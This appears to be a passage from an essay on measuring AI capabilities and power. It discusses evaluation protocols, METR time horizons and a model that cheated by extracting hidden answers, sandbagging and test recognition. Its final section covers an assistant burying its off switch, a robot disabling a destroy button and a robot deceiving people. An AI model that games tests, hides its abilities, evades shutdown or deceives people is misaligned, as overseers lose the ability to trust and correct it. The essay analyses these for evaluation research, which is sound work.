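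Finally, Kevin might succeed for the wrong reason. He may have memorised the labels on these particular vases, or he may be picking out the most worn ones, which happen to be the forgeries. Researchers found a similar problem with BERT, an early language model from Google that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and did worse on sentences written to defeat those rules. Others found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect. Such success can be reliable, so requiring reliability doesn't rule it out.

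### The definition and the test

Harding and Sharadin think that most people who work on machine learning tacitly use a simpler definition, on which a model can do something if there are some background conditions in which it does it reliably. That definition allows a prompt to give away the answer. If the tester writes "The answer is 57. What is 23 + 34?" and does the same for every other sum, a model that can only copy will get them all right. They therefore add a condition. For a model M and a task X, their definition amounts to this:

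A model M can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, M reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at X.

They call an output directed at X a case of "trying" for convenience, but nothing depends on whether a model really tries. If B stands for the background conditions, the definition requires that for some B

P(success | output directed at X, B)

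is high. This resembles Jaster's success rate, with the agent's intention replaced by an explanation of its output. How high the rate must be depends on the ability, and for something like hate speech a single instance may be cause for concern.

They propose a behavioural test of whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. The first three rows of this table use their examples, and the last adds a model whose answers to sums are always off by one.

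| What the model receives | Answer to 23 + 34 | Answer after changing 23 to 24 | Answer after writing "plus" for "+" | Directed at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| An order to output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| An order to output a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | 52, say | 59, say | No |
| The question alone, given to a model that adds one too many | 58 | 59 | 58 | Yes, but wrong |

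The random answers could pass by luck. If all eleven numbers from 50 to 60 are equally likely, the chance that the answer both changes when it should and stays the same when it should is 10/11 × 1/11, or about 8%. If the tester rewords the question in three ways instead of one, the chance falls below 0.1%.

The test can't be used for some tasks. In translation, almost any change to the text changes the correct translation, so there may be no irrelevant changes to make. The test also can't separate two activities that would always produce the same outputs. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers may then have to look inside the model to see what it computes.

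*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) discusses a causal account from psychology, on which a test measures a capability only if the capability exists in the system and produces the scores. A strict supporter of this account might conclude that we should stop talking about measuring models' capabilities. The paper recommends an account that instead defines a capability by its expected relations to other capabilities and test results. Harding and Sharadin's test can be used whichever account is right, because it relies only on what the model would output if the prompt were different.

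### Discarding outputs

In the evaluation protocol, the tester first defines success and assembles a large set of questions. The tester then runs the questions under several sets of background conditions, uses a test chosen in advance to check whether each output is directed at the task, and discards the outputs that aren't. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, it can do the task.

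Suppose a model receives 1,000 sums. It answers 500, getting 475 right, and replies to the rest with jokes. An ordinary score would be 47.5%, but the protocol discards the jokes and gives 95%. If the tester puts the answers into the prompts, the model may score 100%, but the protocol discards those outputs too, because they are all copies.

If we ignore accidental successes, the ordinary score is the product of two factors:

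P(success) = P(directed at the task) × P(success | directed at the task)

Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain what different methods do. Solved examples in a prompt make a model more likely to attempt the intended task by showing it what that task is, while step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to train it further, makes a model much less likely to attempt harmful tasks but usually doesn't change its success rate on those it attempts. This would explain why a clever prompt or a little more training can so easily undo the effect.

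*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition and their distinction between competence and performance. *Position* (2025), which argues that every evaluation needs an explicit theory of capability, considers models from educational testing instead. In one, a test-taker either has or lacks each of several skills. The question 3 + 4 − 1, for example, requires addition and subtraction. Someone with all the skills a question requires still answers it wrongly with probability s, and anyone else guesses correctly with probability g.

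This handles bad luck and lucky guesses, but it can treat a refusal as evidence that a model lacks the skill. Suppose s is 0.1, g is 0.25, and the model is initially as likely to have the skill as to lack it. After three correct answers, the probability that it has the skill rises to 98%. If it instead refuses three times and the tester marks the refusals as wrong, the probability falls to 0.2%, even though the model may have the skill. Harding and Sharadin's protocol avoids this error by not counting refusals. *Position* itself says that theories developed for people need adapting to AI.

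### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a widely used measure of what models can do on their own. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model is likely to complete with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first uses a small set of tasks to find a suitable scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set and fits a curve to the results. If t is the length of the task, the curve has the form

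P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not obtain a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

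| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

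METR did not use Harding and Sharadin's protocol, and Harding and Sharadin do not discuss this result, but the protocol can be applied to it. Applying it means determining whether the model was attempting the task in the runs where it cheated. A tester could check by planting a wrong answer in the hidden source code and leaving the instructions unchanged. A model that was solving the problem would give the same answer as before, while one that was copying would give the planted answer. If the task is to solve the problem within the rules, copying is not an attempt at it, so the protocol discards the run and the relevant estimate is 71 hours. METR usually counts these runs as failed attempts. Counting them as successes credits the model with solving problems when it had only found the answers.

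Discarding the runs in which a model cheats can misstate what it is able to do. Suppose a model works honestly on 40 of 100 long tasks, completes 30 of them, and cheats on the other 60. Discarding the cheating gives a success rate of 75%. But if the model cheated only on tasks it could not solve, it would have completed only 30 of the 100 by honest work. If it cheated out of habit on tasks it could have solved, it would have completed 90. Counting cheating as failure assumes the first case, and counting it as success assumes the second. A measure of power needs the success rate the model would have if it attempted every task honestly, which may differ greatly from its rate on the tasks it happened to attempt that way.

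The interval is wide because discarding the cheating attempts left little evidence. It runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The upper end is nearly 900 times the lower, compared with eight times when cheating counts as failure. METR explains that discarding left no data for several informative long tasks. Harding and Sharadin warn that the protocol's evidence weakens as it discards more outputs, and that testers should be wary of any conclusion about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions.

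METR based its overall judgement on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that this did not alter its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

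The cheating also shows an ability. If the task is to get a passing score by any means, the runs in which the model cheated were attempts at that task, and the successful ones are evidence that it can do it. Someone estimating what an agent could do with access to a company's computers would want to know that it can find hidden files and exploit bugs. That ability needs its own tests, because a time horizon that combines it with honest problem-solving doesn't measure either ability.

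### How often is often enough?

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at a 50% success rate to be at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts it at just over three hours at an 80% success rate. For the same model and tasks, requiring the higher success rate shortens the horizon by a factor of about five or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

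An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5, shows a similar drop. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, gave METR's figures at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures give a value of about 0.8 for b in the formula for the curve. The curve then reaches 90%, the standard used earlier for the golfer and the safe, at about nine minutes, and 99% at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

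A model's chance of success on a particular task can also be far from 50%, even if the task's length matches the model's 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of these tasks were therefore feasible options for GPT-5 and others were not.

Even a perfect record may not establish reliability. In December 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model had broken into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built the network, had expected no model released that year to succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and one with a rate of 90% would have a 28% chance.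 The result therefore makes a rate below 78% unlikely but doesn't show that the rate is as high as 90%. The institute said that its results show minimum capabilities and that the true ones are probably greater. Passing a test can establish that a model has an ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because someone might find a better way to run the test.

### The best prompt as a stand-in for the user

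Harding and Sharadin's definition may be too generous, because it requires success only under "some" background conditions. Suppose a model would give accurate instructions for making a poison, but only after a particular string of 20 tokens that looks like nonsense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 such strings. Even if nobody has a practical way to find the right one, the model has the ability on their definition. This is the same problem as the prisoner's, with the best possible prompt in place of the best possible policy.

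They offer a narrower notion for a model in use, which varies only the conditions that could change in that setting. For a chatbot on a website, the user can change the prompt but not the sampling procedure. This notion still includes the nonsense string, because a user could type it. A measure of feasible options would also have to specify how much searching the user can do, because an attacker with a program that tests millions of prompts has options that a casual user lacks.

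The opposite approach defines ability by the test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) treats capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This definition makes claims about ability easy to check, but it implies that a model loses an ability whenever the tester chooses a worse prompt.

The choice makes a large difference in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that score depended on a specialised layer of software, and the model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. If the specialised software is a background condition, Harding and Sharadin's rule favours the higher score, but if it is elaborate enough to count as part of a new system, the two scores belong to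 different systems.

Conditions that help one model may do nothing for another. *Humains-Junior* (2025) reports a small exploratory comparison of several models with and without a standard prompt that structures their reasoning:

| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% | 74.0% |

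Without the prompt, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are almost level, but with it GPT-4o leads by 11 points. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, as one might give each of two golfers clubs of the right length. Here that means comparing GPT-4o's 85.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 74.3%. With samples of only 100, the smaller differences could be due to chance, and another prompt might have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet more.

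*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares three OpenAI models of different strengths. On the weakest, GPT-4o mini, structured prompts raised the score from 86% to between 91% and 93%. The paper argues that stronger models need such prompts less. If so, tests without structured prompts understate the abilities of older models more than those of newer ones, and part of the apparent progress between them comes from how people ran the tests.

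### When a model declines

Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards refusals regardless of their cause. A model may refuse because it was trained to, because it cannot do the task, or because it has misread the question. If it refuses every time, there are no responses left to score.

They recognise a version of this problem. If training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech, they would want to say it had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. This is the same problem as in the case of Mary and the red candy. They suggest borrowing the requirement that some suitable action be practically available. For a language model, they would measure availability by the probability that it outputs text that counts as performing the action.

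Without some such addition, the definition can imply that UNIFORM is able to do every task. UNIFORM's outputs never depend on its input, so none of them is an attempt at any task. If the condition is an ordinary "if", then "whenever UNIFORM tries, it succeeds" is true of every task, because UNIFORM never tries. A tester therefore has to require a minimum number of attempts before crediting a model with any ability.

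Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. Suppose a model works out each sum correctly and then adds one to hide its skill. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, as in the last row of the table of sums. They therefore count as honest but failed attempts at addition under the behavioural test, and a tester following the protocol would wrongly conclude that the model can't add. The definition handles this case better, because the best explanation of the outputs is that the model is avoiding the right answer, but the tester needs a way to discover this.

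Test scores can sometimes show that a model is failing on purpose. On 100 questions with four choices each, the chance of getting every one wrong by guessing is less than one in a trillion, so a model that gets them all wrong must know most of the answers. A model could hide this by getting a quarter of them right, which would look like guessing.

Researchers study this problem with password-locked models, trained to answer well when the prompt contains a certain string and badly when it doesn't. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, such a model has the ability, because the password is one of the possible background conditions. But a tester who doesn't know the password is like the agent at the safe. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes several ways to recover the hidden ability without the password. A tester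 can put solved examples in the prompt, start the model's answer, or train the model further on a few correct answers. The paper's own method intervenes on particular components inside the model.

Further training may reveal an ability a model already had, or it may create a new one. Harding and Sharadin treat the further-trained model as a new model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the old one. The evidence is stronger when the further training is small compared with what went into the original. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

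Whether training teaches a model an ability or brings out one it already has, which is called elicitation, also depends on the kind of ability. Training on a few hundred questions about history and law can't teach a model chemistry, so if its chemistry score rises, it must have known the chemistry already. If it trains on a few hundred sums and its arithmetic improves, though, it may have learned a method that works for new sums. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal way to separate teaching from elicitation.

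All these methods are less dependable when a model can detect that it is being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, and infers that future versions will always recognise them unless OpenAI changes course. If a model recognises every version of a question as a test, rewording the question can't show whether the model behaves differently in ordinary use.

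### From a general ability to a present one

Harding and Sharadin define a general ability, the kind a tennis player keeps when she has left her racquet at home. They discuss a model with a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together lack it. The AI Security Institute tested its models without the public versions' safeguards against cyberattacks, so its result concerns what the models could do if those safeguards failed or someone removed them.

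The missing condition can also be a correct result from an earlier step of the task. A model that misreads the bars on a chart will get the total wrong even if its arithmetic is perfect. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, measures the success rate with nothing supplied, with the correct results of the earlier steps supplied, and with false results supplied. Supplying the correct results is like handing the tennis player a racquet. It also avoids selective discarding, because the tester supplies the missing step for every question rather than keeping only the questions where the model happened to get it right.

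A general ability to do well on tests may not carry over to a particular job. Harding and Sharadin say that a test should resemble the setting in which people will use the model. METR's tasks are tidier than most work, since they have clear instructions and a computer can usually check the result. Many of the human times for the longest tasks are also estimates. When METR (2026) introduced the current set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

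In November, METR added longer tasks and more tasks that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) repeats a press report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

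Kelly Hong (2026), of the research organisation Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar case from OpenAI's data on tasks inside the company. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. These findings don't show that the test scores were wrong, because work tasks often depend on context that a new arrival lacks, and a model might do better if someone supplied it.

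To estimate the model's agent-relative power in a particular job, testers would therefore have to run it with the information, tools, permissions and filters it will have in that job.

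## An off switch buried in a long menu: from options to an amount of power

An assistant program's off switch is one of 10 items in a settings menu. A person who wants to turn the assistant off has time to inspect 10 items chosen at random, so she is certain to find the switch. The assistant then moves the switch to a menu of 1,000 items. The switch still works, but her chance of finding it is now 10/1,000, or 0.01.

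Suppose the other menu items do nothing of interest, so the assistant either stays on or goes off. POWER is 0.667 with either menu, because an optimal policy selects the switch immediately. The value the person can attain, 1/2 + p/6 under the reward assumption used for the safe, falls from 0.667 to 0.502, just above the 0.5 she would have if the assistant had deleted the switch. A penalty like the one in attainable utility preservation would not discourage burying the switch, even if it covered both her goals and the assistant's, because it compares optimal values, which have not changed.

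Extra options never hurt an optimal planner. If a set T contains everything in a set S and more, then for any goal u,

max over T of u ≥ max over S of u

because the best option in S is also in T. A real person chooses by some procedure, and nothing guarantees that her choice from T will be at least as good as her choice from S. Here she has a fixed number of inspections, and each new item competes for them. With n items her chance is 10/n, which is 91% for 11 items and 83% for 12. By the 90% standard, turning the assistant off stops being a feasible option when the menu reaches 12 items.

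She could avoid the loss by ignoring the new items, but she would have to know which ones to ignore. If the assistant had added them at the bottom and she read from the top, she would lose nothing. A search box would also solve the problem. The harm comes from both the length of the menu and how she searches it.

### Counting options

The idea that more options mean more power has a precise defence. In 1990 the economists Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they give the person choosing. They proposed three axioms:

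1. Any two sets with a single option each give equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank.

Together these axioms imply that freedom depends only on the number of options. By the first axiom, {a} and {b} offer equal freedom, and by the third, so do {a, c} and {b, c}. Repeating this step shows the same for all pairs, then all triples, and so on. By the second axiom, {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, so by the third, {a, b, c} offers more than {a, c}. In the same way, every larger set offers more freedom than every smaller one.

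Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting rule "naive". Under this rule, a second brightness setting that barely differs from the first adds as much freedom as an off switch. Thorstad's Dreamland raised the same problem for POWER.

The long menu raises a different problem, which is what to count. The person's freedom grows a hundredfold if we count the items on the menu, but drops from 10 to zero if we count only the items she could reliably find, because she has only a 1% chance of finding any particular one. The axioms are compatible with the second count, because they concern the options a person has and don't specify whether putting something on a menu gives it to her. A larger set of feasible options can still mean more power, but adding an item to a menu can shrink that set.

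### Averaging over goals

POWER and agent-relative power also turn a set of options into an amount, by averaging over goals. Agent-relative power gave a sensible answer for the person at the menu when only two outcomes mattered. Suppose instead that each item in either menu leads to a different outcome, and that she picks the best of the 10 items she inspects.

| Measure | 10 items | 1,000 items |
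|---|---|---|
| Reachable outcomes | 10 | 1,000 |
| POWER | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| Empowerment | 3.3 bits | 10.0 bits |
| Agent-relative power | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Each outcome weighted by her chance of getting it, then added up | 10 | 10 |
| Feasible options at a 90% standard | 10 | 0 |
| Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ = 2 | 3.3 bits | −3.3 bits |

The first three measures go up. Agent-relative power stays the same, although she has lost almost all control over which outcome she gets. With independent random rewards, the best of 10 outcomes is worth 10/11 on average, whether those 10 are the whole menu or a random sample from a longer one. Most goals drawn this way are easy to satisfy reasonably well. But if her goal assigns a value of 1 to a single outcome, such as turning the assistant off, and 0 to everything else, her expected value falls from 1 to 0.01.

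An average can therefore hide the loss of one important option. The two-outcome model showed that loss only because it distinguished outcomes solely by whether the assistant was on. Weighting each outcome by her chance of getting it, the compromise suggested for the card case, also hides the loss, because a thousand 1% chances add up to the same total as ten certainties.

### Comparing sets of lotteries

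Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* compares the sets of options directly, which avoids choosing a distribution of goals. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Under his simplest definition, one set of lotteries gives more power than another only if it includes the other. This definition can't rank a door to a library against a door that leads to either a kitchen or a garden. A looser definition lets us relabel the outcomes first. If we swap "library" and "kitchen", the second door offers everything the first does and a garden as well, so it gives more power. A stricter definition requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller in every direction. Extra money might meet this requirement if it improved the agent's chances whatever its goal.

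Tarsney wants a ranking of situations to help predict what agents will do. He requires that an agent whose goals we don't know be at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked situation as a lower-ranked one. He assumes little about those goals. His assumptions treat all outcomes alike and exclude only agents that are indifferent between everything. He proves that no ranking of all situations can meet this requirement.

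A small version of his proof uses three hotel rooms. One clerk lets a guest rule out a room and then picks at random between the other two. Another lets a guest name a room, then gives her that room with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5. Every guest values each room at 1 or 0.

| Guest | Rules out a room | Names a room |
|---|---|---|
| Likes two of the rooms | 1 | 4/5 |
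| Likes only one | 1/2 | 3/5 |

A guest who is easy to please wants the first clerk, and one who is hard to please wants the second. If nearly all guests are of one kind, nearly all will choose the same clerk, but we can't tell which one without knowing something about the guests. Any complete ranking must either put one clerk above the other or tie them, and for some mix of guests it will predict their choices badly.

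An average does produce a complete ranking. With independent uniform rewards, ruling out a room is worth 0.625 and naming one is worth 0.6. But this order depends on the choice of distribution, and another distribution that treats the rooms just as evenly reverses it. Tarsney also considers averaging the agent's best chance of bringing about each possible set of outcomes. This average also ranks every pair of situations, but his proof shows that it too will sometimes predict badly.

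### From available to feasible

If the long menu lists every possible outcome, the person who has it has what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The shorter menu gives her less power on his simplest definition, because the long menu includes all of its items and more. But someone who wants one particular outcome and can inspect only 10 items should choose the shorter menu.

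A defender could redraw the decision tree so that its moves are "inspect an item" and "choose an item already inspected", with a limit of 10 inspections. Switching the assistant off with certainty is then no longer among the lotteries available from the long menu. This gives the right answer, but the modeller has put the person's limits into the tree, just as the modeller of the safe decided what the agent could do by listing its actions.

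Collecting the lotteries that the person's own planning would produce for different goals isn't enough either, because we also need to know which goal leads to which lottery. In the example of John's lift with the crossed wires, the collection contains both floors, but he reaches each one only when he wants the other.

The impossibility result still holds after this narrowing, because the hotel guests can carry out everything the clerks offer just by naming a room. Every lottery available in the example is therefore also feasible, and the two clerks still can't be ranked without information about the guests.

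The result doesn't apply if we keep only single outcomes that the agent can secure with certainty. We can always relabel a longer list of outcomes so that it includes a shorter one, so counting ranks every pair of lists. A list of the options an agent can achieve with at least 90% reliability comes close to this, but it gets a complete ranking by leaving out the chances that made the clerks different. Neither clerk can give a guest any particular room that reliably, so both score zero, although each guest has a good reason to prefer one of them.

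### Sen and Morriss

Long before anyone measured the power of AI systems, economists and political theorists worried about the gap between having something and being able to use it. Amartya Sen argued that we should judge how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, rather than by the goods they own. A bicycle, for example, gives transport only to someone who can ride it.

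Sen also describes an effective freedom, which people have when things reliably turn out as they would choose, even if they don't work the controls themselves. An assistant that switched itself off whenever a person asked would give her this freedom, however long its menu was. But she would then depend on the assistant's willingness to obey, and an off switch is supposed to work without that willingness.

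The political theorist Peter Morriss distinguishes ability from ableness. Abilities cover what a person could bring about if certain conditions held, while ableness covers only what she can bring about in her actual conditions. This is close to the distinction between general and specific ability. The person at the long menu can read the labels and press buttons as well as ever, so she keeps the ability to turn the assistant off. But she has lost the ableness to do so, even though nobody has taken any equipment from her.

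Morriss uses the term "vehicle fallacy" for reducing power to the resources that provide it. Inferring that people control a system because it has an off switch looks like an example. Keith Dowding, who holds that Sen's capabilities are themselves a form of individual power, replies that reducing power to resources need not be a fallacy if we measure the resources properly. Measuring the switch properly would mean accounting for where it is and who has to find it. Once we do that, the disagreement makes little difference to the score.

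### A measure for systems that serve people

Heitzig and Potham's measure turns Sen's approach into something an AI system could maximise. Where Sen's approach leaves people to judge which capabilities matter, they include every outcome a person might want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive their formula from axioms, as Pattanaik and Xu did. Among other things, they require that:

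- the score depends on how attainable a person's goals are and not on which goals they are;
- a goal she has no chance of reaching adds nothing;
- making an already likely goal more likely, at the expense of a less likely one, raises the score;
- her power over two unrelated parts of the world adds up.

This gives the same formula as in the prisoner's case, the logarithm of the sum of V(g)^ζ. When every goal is either certain or out of reach, the formula ranks sets exactly as counting does.

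The 2025 version, by Heitzig and Potham, computes V(g), the person's chance of reaching goal g, in two stages. The first predicts what she will do. It combines the earlier mixture of habit and noisy choice with fixed beliefs about how other people behave, and assumes she expects the robot to do the worst thing its commitments allow. The second calculates how often that behaviour would succeed, given what the robot would actually do.

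The pessimism about the robot is meant to give it a reason to label its buttons, not to be realistic. Suppose a robot can perform task A or task B, and a perfectly rational person wants one of them. If the robot commits to two labelled buttons, she gets whichever task she wants and has 1 bit of power. If it performs one of the tasks without offering buttons, she has 0 bits. If it offers two buttons but keeps their effects secret, she presses one at random and succeeds half the time, which gives her −1 bit with ζ = 2, less than she has with no buttons.

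Noisy choice also limits how many options the robot should offer. If each of k items achieves a different goal, the person picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how rational she is. Her power is greatest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

so a robot maximising it would avoid overwhelming her with options. Heitzig and Potham contrast this with a robot that maximised empowerment, which would offer as many as it could.

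The best menu is still surprisingly long, with about 147 items when β = 5 and ζ = 2, and she picks the item she wants only half the time. With ζ = 2, her success rate on the best menu is about half for any reasonably high β. For her to succeed about 90% of the time, ζ would have to be about 10, which, with β still at 5, would shorten the best menu to 16 items.

For the off switch, the two ways of modelling the person give opposite answers:

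| Model of the person | Chance of choosing the right item, 10 and 1,000 items | Power, 10 and 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects 10 items at random | 100% and 1% | 3.3 and −3.3 bits |
| Chooses noisily, β = 5 | 94% and 13% | 3.2 and 4.1 bits |

A robot that used the noisy model would prefer the menu of 1,000 items, although a person who wanted to turn it off would usually fail. Turning the robot off counts as only one goal among many, so the 990 extra goals outweigh the loss. If that goal counted about ten times as much as each of the others, the two menus would tie. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could weight goals by how likely people are to have them, but turning the robot off may be important even if people rarely want to do it.

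Heitzig and Potham also model a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The robot will usually enable the pause button and disable the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. In their numerical example, the person can achieve the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help, and the robot expects her to press each enabled button 1% of the time. It then never enables the destroy button. If it expects her to press that button only 0.1% of the time, it enables the button when she could achieve more than about 92 of the 100 goals without the robot. A robot built to increase human power could therefore have a reason to disable an off switch that people might use.

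There is little evidence that the approach works in practice. Heitzig and Potham tested it in a small grid world where a simulated person stood behind a locked door. The robot wasn't told which square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. More access meant more power in this world, so the experiment didn't test whether the robot would treat a confusing set of options correctly.

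### The model of the person

The strongest objection to agent-relative measures is that someone has to model the person. Replacing the optimal policy with a description of how she searches, makes mistakes and gives up makes the score more relevant, but an error in that description leads to an error in measuring her power. The previous table shows that such an error can change whether her power seems to rise or fall.

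Data may not be enough to make the assistant's model of human behaviour accurate, because the model has to predict what the person would do for each possible goal, including goals she has never had. There may be plenty of records of people changing the volume and almost none of people urgently trying to turn an assistant off. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, and so a kind of wishful thinking about human behaviour. If the model predicts that people read every item in a long menu, the assistant will calculate that they lost no power when it moved the off switch there.

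If a measure depends on a person's beliefs, a system can also change the score by changing those beliefs. Some of these changes are desirable, such as telling the person where the switch is, which raises her value from 0.502 to 0.667. But if a false notice said that the switch no longer exists, she would stop looking for it, and her value would fall to 0.5 while POWER stayed the same.

False beliefs can raise the score too. Overconfidence alone isn't enough, because Heitzig and Potham use the robot's estimate of how often people will succeed and not the people's own. A false belief has to change what they do. Heitzig and Potham give an example with two perfectly rational people who each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect:

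| What they do | First person's chance | Second person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other to defect, since 1/3 is more than 1/6, and by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate. If both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects, so one of them has only a 1/3 chance. If the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate and both have a 3/4 chance. The measure favours equality between people, so it is higher for the second result, and a robot maximising it would mislead them both.

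Heitzig and Potham are not sure this is undesirable, since the two people together have more power by the measure. That seems too generous to the robot. The two people succeed more often, but only because the robot controls what they believe, and either would act differently if she knew the truth. Their chance of success now depends on the robot keeping up the deception, and the measure does not account for this.

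They suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot expects them to do. This would discourage the robot from misleading the pair, but it would not cover the false notice about the switch, because that notice is about a menu and not another person. A broader penalty for false beliefs would need a model of what people believe about everything that affects their options, which is harder to get right than a model of how they search a menu.

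For something as simple as an off switch, it may be better to test whether real people can find it. Asking a hundred users to turn the assistant off would reveal both the long menu and the false notice, without any theory of how people search. The trial would have to use the menu and messages that users normally see, because an assistant that recognised the trial could move the switch back to the top.
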